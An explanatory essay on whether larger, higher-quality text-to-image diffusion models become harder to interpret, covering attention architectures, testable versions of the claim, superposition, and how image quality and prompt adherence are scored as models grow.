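# Do larger image generators become harder to interpret? The claimed tradeoff with image quality and how to test it

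## How text-to-image models work and what can be inspected in them

A text-to-image model is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. One claim is that as these models grow larger and make better pictures, it becomes harder to understand how they work inside and to trace a picture back to the words of its prompt.

Whether a larger image generator is harder to interpret depends on what an investigator's tools can extract from it. That depends in turn on the network's design, which has changed a good deal as models have grown. Size could plausibly make a network harder to understand, but nobody can read through even one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, let alone twelve billion.

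Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. According to *ResDiT* (2025), they largely replaced the older generative adversarial networks because they are more stable and can make faithful images from complicated prompts.

### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A text encoder processes a prompt such as "a cat on grass before a wall", a denoising network produces a small coded version of the picture, and a decoder expands the code into pixels.

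The text encoder here is the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a vector of 768 numbers for each. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "wall" also contains some information about "cat" and "grass".

The coded picture is a latent grid, made by an autoencoder that was trained beforehand to shrink pictures and expand them again with little visible loss. Each side shrinks eightfold, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers to store, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, or 16,384 in total. Rombach and colleagues use this grid because, they argue, most of the bits in a digital image encode detail too fine for anyone to notice, and a generator that works on pixels has to process all of it.

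Training the denoiser is simple to describe. Take the grid z of a real picture, add random noise ε in an amount set by a timestep t, and have the network estimate the noise from the result. The training loss is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where z_t is the noisy grid, τ(y) stands for the text encoder's vectors for the caption y, and ε_θ is the network's estimate.

To generate an image, the program fills a grid with pure noise and passes it to the network with the timestep and the prompt's vectors. The network estimates the noise, a sampling rule removes part of it, and the cleaner grid goes back into the network, commonly for 20 to 50 rounds. In a picture of an animal on grass, the early rounds typically produce little more than a blob on a green band with a flat background, and fur and blades of grass appear late. The network uses the same weights at every timestep but receives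 very different inputs, so a statement about what some part of it does has to specify the timestep.

The loop has one more ingredient, guidance. At each timestep the network makes two estimates, ε_c with the prompt and ε_∅ with an empty one, and the sampler uses

ε_∅ + s(ε_c − ε_∅).

With s = 1, this is the ordinary estimate. A larger s exaggerates the prompt's contribution. In Rombach and colleagues' test of a 1.45-billion-parameter model, guidance at s = 1.5 reduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, from 23.31 to 12.63 without changing any parameters.

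Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use a variant called rectified flow, which mixes the clean grid x₀ with noise ε along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. This changes little for an investigator, since there is still a noisy grid and a series of timesteps. *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls these systems diffusion models for convenience.

### How the words reach the picture

In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid through several layers and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers placed along the way. In each of them every image position supplies a query vector, and every token supplies a key vector and a value vector. Stack these as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and the layer computes

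softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each token, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to one. The position then receives the values mixed in those proportions.

For example, suppose d = 4 and the query at a position on the cat's flank has products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys for "cat", "grass" and "wall". Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position therefore receives mostly the value vector of "cat", with some of "grass" and a little of "wall". Repeating this for every position and keeping only the weight on "cat" gives a cross-attention map for "cat", a grid of numbers that can be laid over the picture.

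A single word has many such maps. Each layer runs several copies of the calculation in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) indexes the scores by position, head and word, separately for every layer and timestep, and uses 30 timesteps per picture. With 16 cross-attention layers of 8 heads each (numbers chosen for illustration), the word "cat" alone would have 3,840 maps. Some are finer than others because the U-Net changes the size of its grid.

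Two properties of this arrangement make the model easier to inspect. Convolutions roughly preserve spatial position, so a position in an inner layer corresponds to a patch of the final picture, as Tang and colleagues point out. Every layer also computes its keys and values from the same encoder output at every timestep, so the column for "cat" always refers to the same vector.

### What joint attention changes

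In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) replaced the U-Net denoiser with a transformer, a stack of attention blocks without convolutions. The transformer cuts the latent grid into patches and puts them in one sequence with the text vectors, where every element can attend to every other. The text vectors change from block to block instead of staying fixed. Text and image have separate sets of weights but share the attention operation.

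A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image has 4,096 patches, and the text has 154 positions, so each head in each block produces a 4,250 by 4,250 table of weights. The corner of this table where image positions draw on text positions corresponds to the old kind of map, but its numbers mean something slightly different.

The weights on the words no longer sum to one. If the position on the cat's flank in the earlier example can also attend to two neighboring patches, each with a product of 4, the exponentials sum to 25.89 and the weight on "cat" drops from 0.67 to 0.29, even though the position matches the word as well as before. The weights on the other words shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between words stay the same.

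The text vectors also change, because text positions attend to image positions as well. After a few blocks, the vector at the "cat" position contains some information about the image being generated. In Stable Diffusion 3, the word has two positions, because the sequence includes the prompt once as encoded by a pair of CLIP models and once as encoded by T5, a language model from Google. An investigator has to decide whether to read one or add them up.

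Some information from the prompt reaches the network without passing through attention. Esser and colleagues also feed the network a single summary vector of the whole prompt, which rescales activity throughout the blocks, and no attention map shows that influence. The same problem occurs in SDXL, a large U-Net that also has a summary vector, so it isn't specific to transformers.

Model size does not cause these complications. A small transformer with joint attention has all of them, and a very large U-Net would avoid most of them. Being a transformer does not determine whether a model has them either, because some transformers, such as the PixArt models, keep cross-attention. Esser and colleagues tested a transformer with that layout and found that it trained less well than their own design.

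### What "larger" can mean

People usually give a model's size as the parameter count of its image network, the U-Net. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, report 860 million parameters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 865 million for 2.1 and 2.6 billion for SDXL. However, Tang and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 2.0 as having 1.1 billion parameters, a count that must include more than the U-Net.

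The text encoder can be much larger than the image network. In Stable Diffusion 3, the T5 text encoder has 4.7 billion parameters, while the image network in the smaller version has 2 billion. How much T5 helps depends on the prompt. When Esser and colleagues removed it from their 8-billion-parameter model, raters liked the look of the images just as much. Against the full model, the version without T5 won 46% of comparisons on prompt adherence and 38% on rendering written text, where 50% would be a tie.

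The third sense of "larger" is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It rises with both parameter count and the number of training steps, so a small network trained for a long time can use more compute than a large one trained briefly. The largest run in Esser and colleagues' study took about 5 × 10²² operations.

A model that is larger in the first sense has more parts to inspect. In Esser and colleagues' size series, the depth sets both the number of attention blocks and the number of heads in each block. Depth 18 gives 324 heads and depth 38 gives 1,444, and each head produces its own attention map, a table of weights, at every timestep. More maps don't necessarily make an explanation worse, because an investigator may average them or find that a few contain most of the signal.

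Larger networks usually make better pictures, other things equal. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks generated pictures for the objects, counts, colors and positions in the prompt, the same series' score rises from 0.58 at depth 18 to 0.68 at depth 38. But the same paper reports comparable gains with no added parameters. Replacing half the training captions with detailed machine-written ones raised a depth-15 model's score from 0.43 to 0.50. Fine-tuning on human preferences raised the depth-38 model's score from 0.68 to 0.71, and higher resolution raised it to 0.74.

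Chen, Ge and colleagues (2024) report in *PixArt-Σ* that their model achieves better image quality and prompt adherence than SDXL with an image network of 0.6 billion parameters, less than a quarter the size of SDXL's. They credit better training images and longer, more accurate captions. Only the image network is small, since the model also uses a T5-XXL-class text encoder several times that size. Still, a smaller image network can produce better images, so a claim that larger and better models are harder to interpret needs to specify whether size or quality is responsible.

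### The models, old and new

Six models recur in the evidence:

- Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) is a U-Net with cross-attention and one CLIP text encoder.
- Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) has almost the same U-Net with a different text encoder, OpenCLIP.
- Stable Diffusion XL, or SDXL (2023), has a U-Net three times as large and two text encoders.
- Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) is the 2-billion-parameter release of Esser and colleagues' joint-attention transformer.
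- PixArt-Sigma (2024), written PixArt-Σ by its makers, is the 0.6-billion-parameter transformer that keeps cross-attention.
- Flux (2024), from the company Black Forest Labs, is a 12-billion-parameter joint-attention transformer.

Flux's makers published its code and some of its weights but no technical account, so the standard description comes from *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), which reconstructs the architecture from the code. It describes 19 blocks with separate weights for text and image, followed by blocks that process both with the same weights. FLUX.1 [dev], the version most open to researchers, is "guidance-distilled", meaning it takes the guidance strength as an input and approximates the guided result directly, instead of combining two estimates at each timestep.

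All six are old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on November 4, announces a model available through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and an API, and puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week. Outsiders cannot inspect the model's internals. Among models with a published design, successors to Stable Diffusion 3 are still current. *DiTailed* (2026), from July, describes modern rectified-flow models as relying on powerful pretrained text encoders, and traces their architecture through the joint text-image transformer. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) cites HiDream-O1-Image, a 2026 model whose title includes the phrase "pixel-level unified transformer". This suggests that newer designs may be abandoning the latent grid too, and results on a 2022 U-Net are a poor guide to a model like that.

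### Four things to inspect

An investigator studying a closed model can see only its outputs. She can swap "cat" for "dog" in the prompt, keep the starting noise the same, and compare the pictures. But this comparison may not isolate what the word does. In pilot experiments, Tang and colleagues found that even minor changes to the input gave significantly different images. When they held the layout fixed and varied only an adjective, the whole picture changed, not just the object the adjective described.

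The other three need access to the network itself. Attention is the most convenient because the model computes the attention weights anyway, and they are organized by word and position. The weights show where the model uses a word, but they don't show that the word caused what appears there.

Researchers can also inspect units, which are single neurons or channels. They usually collect the image patches that activate a unit most strongly and look for what the patches share. If every patch shows fur, "fur" is a reasonable first guess at a label. Often the patches share nothing obvious, or they fall into two or three unrelated groups.

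Because of that difficulty, researchers look at features, which are directions in the network's activity that each stand for one property, even when the property is spread over many units. They usually find these with a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that re-expresses the activity at some layer as a few active features out of a large set. The autoencoder has its own size and training run, so when a bigger generator's features look less clear, the autoencoder may be the cause.

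## Stating the claim so that it can fail

The claim that larger and better image generators are harder to interpret is too vague to test. Blurrier attention maps would count as support, and so would units that are harder to label. Even if the maps became sharper and the units easier to label, a defender could still point out that the larger model has more attention heads to examine. To test the claim, researchers must specify what gets worse, what the experimenter changes, and which result would count against it.

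### Four versions of the claim

Version (a) is the behavioral claim that as models grow, their pictures show less of what the prompt asked for. A series of models of different sizes would refute it if the larger models followed prompts at least as well as the smaller ones. In Esser and colleagues' series, scores on GenEval, a test of prompt adherence, rose with model depth, which is already some evidence against the claim.

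Version (a) isn't about interpretability, since a model can follow prompts perfectly without anyone understanding how. But it affects the other versions. If a model leaves out a cat that the prompt asked for, there is no cat region to trace. The tracing test is therefore easier for a small model that fails on prompts with many objects than for a large model that draws everything, unless the tester keeps only the prompts that both models satisfy.

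Version (b) is that word-to-region attribution gets less accurate as models get larger. We can test this by comparing the region that a method assigns to "cat" with an outline of the cat in the image and scoring the overlap. If the score stayed the same or rose with model size, that would refute (b). A falling score would not be enough to establish (b), because the attribution method may be at fault. For example, joint attention lowers the weights on all the words, so a method with a fixed cutoff could miss the cat. Version (b) therefore has to be stated for either one fixed method or the best method available for each model. Most people probably care about the best method, although that choice favors whichever architecture researchers have spent the most time on.

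Version (c) is that people find a larger model's units or features harder to understand. If people can predict what activates a unit in a large model as well as they can in a small one, (c) fails. But (c) could mean either that the typical unit is less clear or that the whole model takes more work to understand. A larger model usually has more attention heads, so labeling them all takes longer even if each one is just as clear.

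Measuring the share of neurons a model needs can lead to a different conclusion than counting them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 language models has to keep active on a given token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the number rose about twentyfold. The larger models therefore seem easier to interpret if we go by the share, but harder if we go by the number.

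Version (d) is the claim that, at a fixed model size, the best achievable interpretability falls as image quality rises. If F_N(q) is the best interpretability score that a model with N parameters can reach at quality q, then (d) means that this quality-interpretability frontier falls as q rises. A design change that improves both scores at the same size doesn't refute (d), because it shows only that the old design wasn't the best available, and improving the new design may still involve a tradeoff. A flat frontier would refute (d), because the best-looking model of that size could then be as interpretable as any other. Nobody can observe F_N directly, only the models that people have trained so far, so a practical test of (d) has to list the designs and training methods it covers.

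### Correlation, cause and frontier

Versions (a) to (c) can each be read as a claim about released models, that the larger ones score worse, or as a causal claim, that increasing a model's size while keeping the rest of the recipe the same would lower its score. The first reading is enough for someone choosing between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux, because each comes with its own architecture, text encoder and training data. A lab deciding how large to make its next model needs the causal version, and a size series is the direct way to test it.

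Version (d) doesn't mention a change in size at all, so it can be true while size helps. Suppose a lab trains a small and a large model, each once in the ordinary way and once with a constraint that makes it more interpretable. All the scores here are invented:

| | Ordinary training | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | quality 50, interpretability 60 | quality 40, interpretability 70 |
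| Large model | quality 80, interpretability 65 | quality 70, interpretability 75 |

At either size, the constraint raises interpretability by 10 points and lowers quality by 10 points, so (d) holds. But the large model scores higher than the small one on both measures, whether or not the lab applies the constraint. Even the constrained large model scores 20 points higher on quality and 15 points higher on interpretability than the unconstrained small one.

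A scatter plot of the four models would hide both the tradeoff within each size and the benefit of size. The two effects nearly cancel, so the correlation between quality and interpretability across the models is only 0.14. Releasing only some of the models would be even more misleading. Suppose a university releases the constrained small model and a company releases the unconstrained large one. The public would see quality rise from 40 to 80 and interpretability fall from 70 to 65, and might reasonably but wrongly blame size for the drop.

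A similar pattern exists in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They measured capability by the training loss, and interpretability by the number of connections in the smallest part of the network that could still do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. At a fixed total size, forcing more weights to zero reduced the number of connections needed but made the predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and interpretability.

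The result is narrow, because the models are small and Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. But the result does mean that the invented table shows more than a logical possibility.

### Equal quality or equal training

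Comparing a small and a large model that make equally good pictures tests a different claim, because quality is partly an effect of size.

In the invented example, each one-point gain in quality lowers interpretability by one point. The small model's scores lie on the line I = 110 − Q and the large model's on I = 145 − Q, where Q is quality and I is interpretability. With ordinary training, the large model scores 65 for interpretability and the small model 60, a difference of 5 points. At the small model's quality of 50, the large model would score 95, a difference of 35 points.

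The 5 points are the total effect of size, which includes whatever size does by way of better pictures. The 35 points are the direct effect, with quality held fixed. The large model also gains 30 points of quality, each of which costs a point of interpretability:

5 = 35 − 30

With slightly different numbers, the two effects have opposite signs. If the large model's line were I = 130 − Q, ordinary training would leave it at 50, 10 points less interpretable than the small model, but at equal quality it would still be 20 points more interpretable. It would then be true both that larger models are more interpretable at equal quality and that each new, larger model is harder to understand. The claim that models become harder to interpret as they grow and make better pictures concerns the total effect, because better pictures are one result of growth.

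Equal-quality comparisons are also harder to carry out. The example has no large model with a quality of 50, so the figure of 95 depends on extending a line 20 points past the last observation. A lab could make such a model by stopping its training early, giving it worse captions or tightening the constraint, but each of these might affect interpretability differently. A released small model that matches a much larger one in quality usually had some other advantage, as PixArt-Σ did over SDXL in its training images and captions, and that advantage could also explain any difference in interpretability.

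Gao and colleagues' experiment shows how much it can matter whether models are compared at equal loss or at equal compute. At equal loss, their sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to reach a given capability, so a comparison at equal compute would be between a competent ordinary model and a far weaker sparse one.

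"Equal training" can mean the same number of training steps or the same compute. With the same compute, a model four times as large gets only about a quarter of the steps, so it might look hard to interpret because it is undertrained.

### Superposition could ease or worsen

The main theoretical argument about size concerns superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so that several features share units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. In the standard model, a layer's activity is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another. Any further directions must overlap with these, so reading off one feature also picks up some of the others. This interference is tolerable as long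 as few features are present at once.

Larger models might be easier to interpret because wider layers give them more units to dedicate to their features, so what activates each unit should be less ambiguous. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) describe this argument for image classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites toy models in which adding neurons to a layer left fewer of them with mixed meanings. The opposing argument is that larger models also learn more features, which use up the extra units.

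Both arguments are right in a toy model, at different widths. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained small networks to store and recover 10,000 features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. Narrow networks represented some of the features and left out the rest. As width increased, the number of represented features at first grew faster than the number of dimensions, so crowding, the number of features per dimension, increased. Crowding peaked near a critical width, where the network represented every feature. Beyond that width there were no more features to add, so doubling the width halved the crowding. The critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features and n is the total, which gives about 265 for these networks, up to a constant factor.

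It's hard to know where an image generator would fall on this curve. Guo and colleagues fixed the list of features in advance, but a larger generator might pick up increasingly rare things in its training pictures. They also found that the critical width is larger when some features are much rarer than others, as is surely the case in photographs.

Interference depends on the number of features the network picks out in each picture (E) as well as on its width (m). In Guo and colleagues' approximation, when features far outnumber dimensions, the variance of the noise on each reading is proportional to E/m. Doubling the width halves this variance if E stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if the wider network also picks out twice as many features in each picture.

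Real language models seem to represent many features in shared dimensions while limiting the interference between them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open language models, and their measurements fit a toy model in which the squared overlap between features shrinks in inverse proportion to width. A larger model could therefore be easier to interpret even if many features still share its dimensions, because each pair interferes less.

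Studies of single neurons give more mixed results. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 neurons at each size of language model and found that neurons in larger models were less dedicated to a single feature, as the pessimistic argument predicts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found no single trend. As models grew, some features gained their own neurons, others split into finer features, and many stayed the same or changed more or less at random.

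Mixed neurons don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of feature directions can make every neuron respond to several features while the directions stay at right angles. For example, in a layer with two units, "fur" might raise both units equally, while "grass" raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Each unit responds to both features, but anyone who knows the two directions can separate them perfectly. So version (c) could be true of a model's units and false of its features.

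Superposition may not be the right explanation for image models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (Goodfire, October 2026) revisited InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had seemed to consist almost entirely of uninterpretable mixtures. Cammarata blames architectural problems and weak interpretability tools. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) raise a similar doubt about language models. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

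If Cammarata is right, superposition was a poor guide to InceptionV1, the best-studied image network, and changing its design improved interpretability more than anyone has shown that changing a network's size does. The design changes were originally meant to help deep layers learn, so they also illustrate why a joint improvement can't refute (d). InceptionV1 was far inside its frontier, so it had room to improve in both respects.

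### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who did much of the early work on reading the units of image classifiers, has suggested that interpretability falls, rises and then falls again as models get stronger. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 essay by Evan Hubinger, describes a graph that Olah liked to use. In this graph, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to interpret. Slightly stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Interpretability then rises as models become strong enough to form crisp concepts, up to about human level. Beyond that level it falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become alien to people.

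In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a later forum post about the graph, Olah writes that he drew the graph for a talk in about 2017, as a "vague intuition" that may or may not be true. The observations behind it came from image classifiers. He found that a model with no hidden layer that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional models on small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. Olah calls these observations neither rigorous nor systematic, and lists other possible explanations for them, including overfitting, superposition and quirks of vision models.

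The horizontal axis of the graph is model strength, not size. In the comparison Olah cites most often, InceptionV1 is stronger and clearer than AlexNet, even though it has 6.8 million parameters and AlexNet has about 60 million. The curve doesn't directly predict what happens when someone adds parameters to a fixed design.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the curve holds for language models. In an exchange quoted in the forum post, he says that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, which is "completely unlike images". The post's author replies that this could still fit the curve if one-layer transformers are at its high left end and today's large models are still in the valley.

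That reply makes the curve hard to test, because if its defenders can decide afterwards where each model sits on it, falling, rising and level scores all fit. A test would require someone to specify the turning points in advance and then train models of at least four sizes, the minimum needed to show a fall, a rise and another fall. Another participant suggests that the curve might reappear if the vertical axis showed how much of a model's ability people can explain in total, instead of as a fraction. This is the same ambiguity as in (c), and it can change the answer here too. For image generators, the curve is mainly a reason not to assume that a trend between two sizes continues to a third.

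### Finding no effect and showing a small one

A comparison of model sizes may well end in "no significant difference", which means that the data would not be very surprising if size had no effect. The same data might be equally unsurprising if size had a large effect, particularly in a small study.

Suppose researchers decide, before seeing the data, that a drop of less than 5 points in an interpretability score is too small to matter. In a hypothetical study of a few units, the large model scores 4 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 points lower to 4 points higher. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a drop of 12 points remains possible. In a second hypothetical study, with thousands of units, the large model scores 1 point lower, with an interval from 1.8 to 0.2 points lower. This difference is significant but too small to matter. Only the second study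 counts against the claim that size does serious harm, because its interval excludes a drop of 5 points or more.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine released image classifiers, from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, by asking people to pick which of two images activated a unit more strongly. With natural example images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the differences between models were not significant, and the researchers concluded that there were "no practically relevant" differences.

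The significance tests can't support that conclusion by themselves. Nine models make 36 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons requires stronger evidence for each difference, so the tests can easily miss real ones. The narrow spread of the scores is better evidence that the differences are small. To make the case, the researchers would have to say how large a difference matters and show that the confidence intervals exclude differences that large. Even then, the models differ in architecture and training data as well as size, so if a large model scores about the same as a small one, a better design could have offset a harmful effect of size.

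## Scoring image quality and prompt adherence as models grow

Researchers can test version (a) of the claim, that larger models follow their prompts less well, by scoring the models' images, without looking inside the models. To test for a tradeoff, they also need to score image quality. There are several ways to score both prompt adherence and image quality, and the choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

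### Image quality

The most common quality score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Researchers run a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and keep the numbers from a late layer as a description of each picture. They then treat each set of descriptions as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. With r for real and g for generated, the distance is

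FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better.

If the description were a single number, FID would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose real pictures have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures). A generator with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 gets an FID of 1, and so does a generator with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. FID therefore gives the same score to a generator whose pictures are slightly off on average and one whose pictures are too much alike.

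The features can also make the score misleading. Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and patterns that resemble ImageNet's classes strongly influence the score. Newer distances use the same formula with different features, usually from CLIP or from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Changing the features can reverse a ranking. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (Kim, Kwon and Uh, 2024) compared generators of human faces. ProjectedGAN, which sometimes produced babies with beards, had a better FID than the diffusion model iDDPM (5.45 against 7.31), but iDDPM scored better with CLIP features (2.39 against 3.63).

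The alternative is to ask people. Public "arenas" show users two pictures and rank the models by which pictures users choose. Because votes are expensive, researchers also train networks such as ImageReward and HPSv2 to predict them. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a weakness in HPSv2. A model trained on unfiltered web pictures often put meme-style text into its images, and HPSv2 tended to give those images higher scores.

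Votes also mix quality with adherence, since a person may prefer a picture because it looks better or because it has the right number of cats. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) show in *GenOlympiad* that the two can diverge. On their 801 difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, a coding model that draws by writing a program, met all the hard requirements 37.5% of the time, while the image model GPT-Image-2.5 did so only 14.9% of the time. But the image model scored higher on looks, 5.51 to 4.61 out of 10.

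### Prompt adherence

The simplest adherence score is CLIPScore. CLIP has an image encoder E_I as well as a text encoder E_T, and the score for a picture x and a text a is

CLIPScore = 100 × cos(E_I(x), E_T(a))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. As Kim and colleagues point out, the scores fall in a narrow range, and opposite descriptions of the same picture can score about equally well.

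GenEval instead checks specific facts, using 553 short prompts. An object detector looks for the objects, CLIP identifies their colors, and a program works out their relative positions from the boxes around them. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results agreed with human judgment on 83% of pictures when GenEval came out. But some correct pictures, such as one of a suitcase under a table, are likely to fail because the two boxes overlap too much.

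Question-answering scores are more flexible. For TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into N questions with known answers a_i. A second model, which can read images, gives answers â_i from the picture, and the score is the share that match:

TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[â_i = a_i]

VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the prompt, and takes the probability that the image-reading model assigns to "Yes".

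Kamath and colleagues combine the two ideas in Soft-TIFA, which has one question for each object, attribute or relation and averages the probabilities of the right answers. Suppose these are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The ordinary average is 0.68, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 0.56. The geometric mean penalizes a single failure more, so it comes closer to measuring whether the whole picture is right. Given one correct and one incorrect picture at random, Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

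In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles et al. (2025) tested a wide range of prompt adherence scores and found that which one works best can depend on the setting.

### Drift, ceilings and floors

Adherence scores can also go out of date. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures made from GenEval's prompts and compared them with GenEval's automatic scores. They also had people score pictures made from GenEval 2's harder prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed for seven of the eight models they tested.

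| Model | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, human | GenEval, human, rewritten prompts | GenEval 2, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | 2.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 | 14.3 |
| Flux.1 [dev] | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 26.8 |
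| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 | 31.0 |

GenEval's automatic score is within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, a set of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. When Bagel, a 2025 model, drew a dining table that looked different, the detector labeled it a bench.

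This drift could produce false evidence for version (a). Flux has six times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but trails it by 7 points on GenEval's automatic score for prompt adherence. By human judgment it trails by only 2 points, and with rewritten prompts it leads by 9. A researcher who used only the automatic score would have concluded that the larger model was clearly worse.

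A later audit supports the same conclusion. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image generators, reports that GenEval marked 227 of the method's pictures as failures. GPT-5.5 rechecked them and judged that 190 satisfied the prompt. The audit covered only the failures, so it doesn't show how many bad pictures GenEval passes.

GenEval is also nearly at its ceiling, since people judge about 95% or more of the best models' pictures correct. GenEval 2 is harder because its 800 prompts combine three to ten elements, as in "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Even with rewritten prompts, no model got more than 35.8% of the prompts entirely right. Question-answering judges also become less reliable on newer generators. Kamath and colleagues tried VQAScore with three image-reading models of different ages, and each agreed less with people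 about generators released after it.

Newer tests are broader or harder. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) has prompts based on real design work in fields such as games and fashion. *DynEval* (2026) scores adherence and quality together. In GenOlympiad, the image-reading model first draws boxes and lines on the picture as evidence. On 117 questions that needed such evidence, this raised agreement with human judges from 68.4% to 91.5%.

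On a very hard test, by contrast, weak models all score close to zero. Hu and colleagues scored the open model Sana at 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters, and it met all the hard requirements on 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.0% of prompts. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 klein both scored 2.9%. Scores this low depend on a few prompts the model happened to get right, so they are almost no evidence about the effect of size. Hu and colleagues also leave out pictures whose contents the evaluator can't locate, which happens more often with weaker models, so the models aren't all graded on the same prompts. To compare sizes, a test needs prompts that small models sometimes get right and large ones sometimes get wrong.

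### Adherence as models grow

In *Bigger is not Always Better*, Mei, Tu and colleagues (2024) trained the series of models with the widest range of sizes, from 39 million to 5 billion parameters. The 12 models share the design of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and differ only in the number of channels in the U-Net. Each model trained for 500,000 steps on about 600 million captioned pictures. The team then generated 30,000 pictures with each model from COCO captions, using 50 sampling steps and the same guidance strength.

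| U-Net parameters | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| 223 million | 23.76 | 0.310 |
| 2 billion | 20.98 | 0.312 |
| 5 billion | 20.14 | 0.314 |

The CLIPScores here are not multiplied by 100. FID and CLIPScore both improve slightly with size. A 22-fold increase in size lowered FID by 3.6 points, while guidance alone lowered it by 10.7 in Rombach and colleagues' test of a single model. CLIPScore rose by 0.004, and its range is so narrow that it's hard to know whether anyone would notice the difference.

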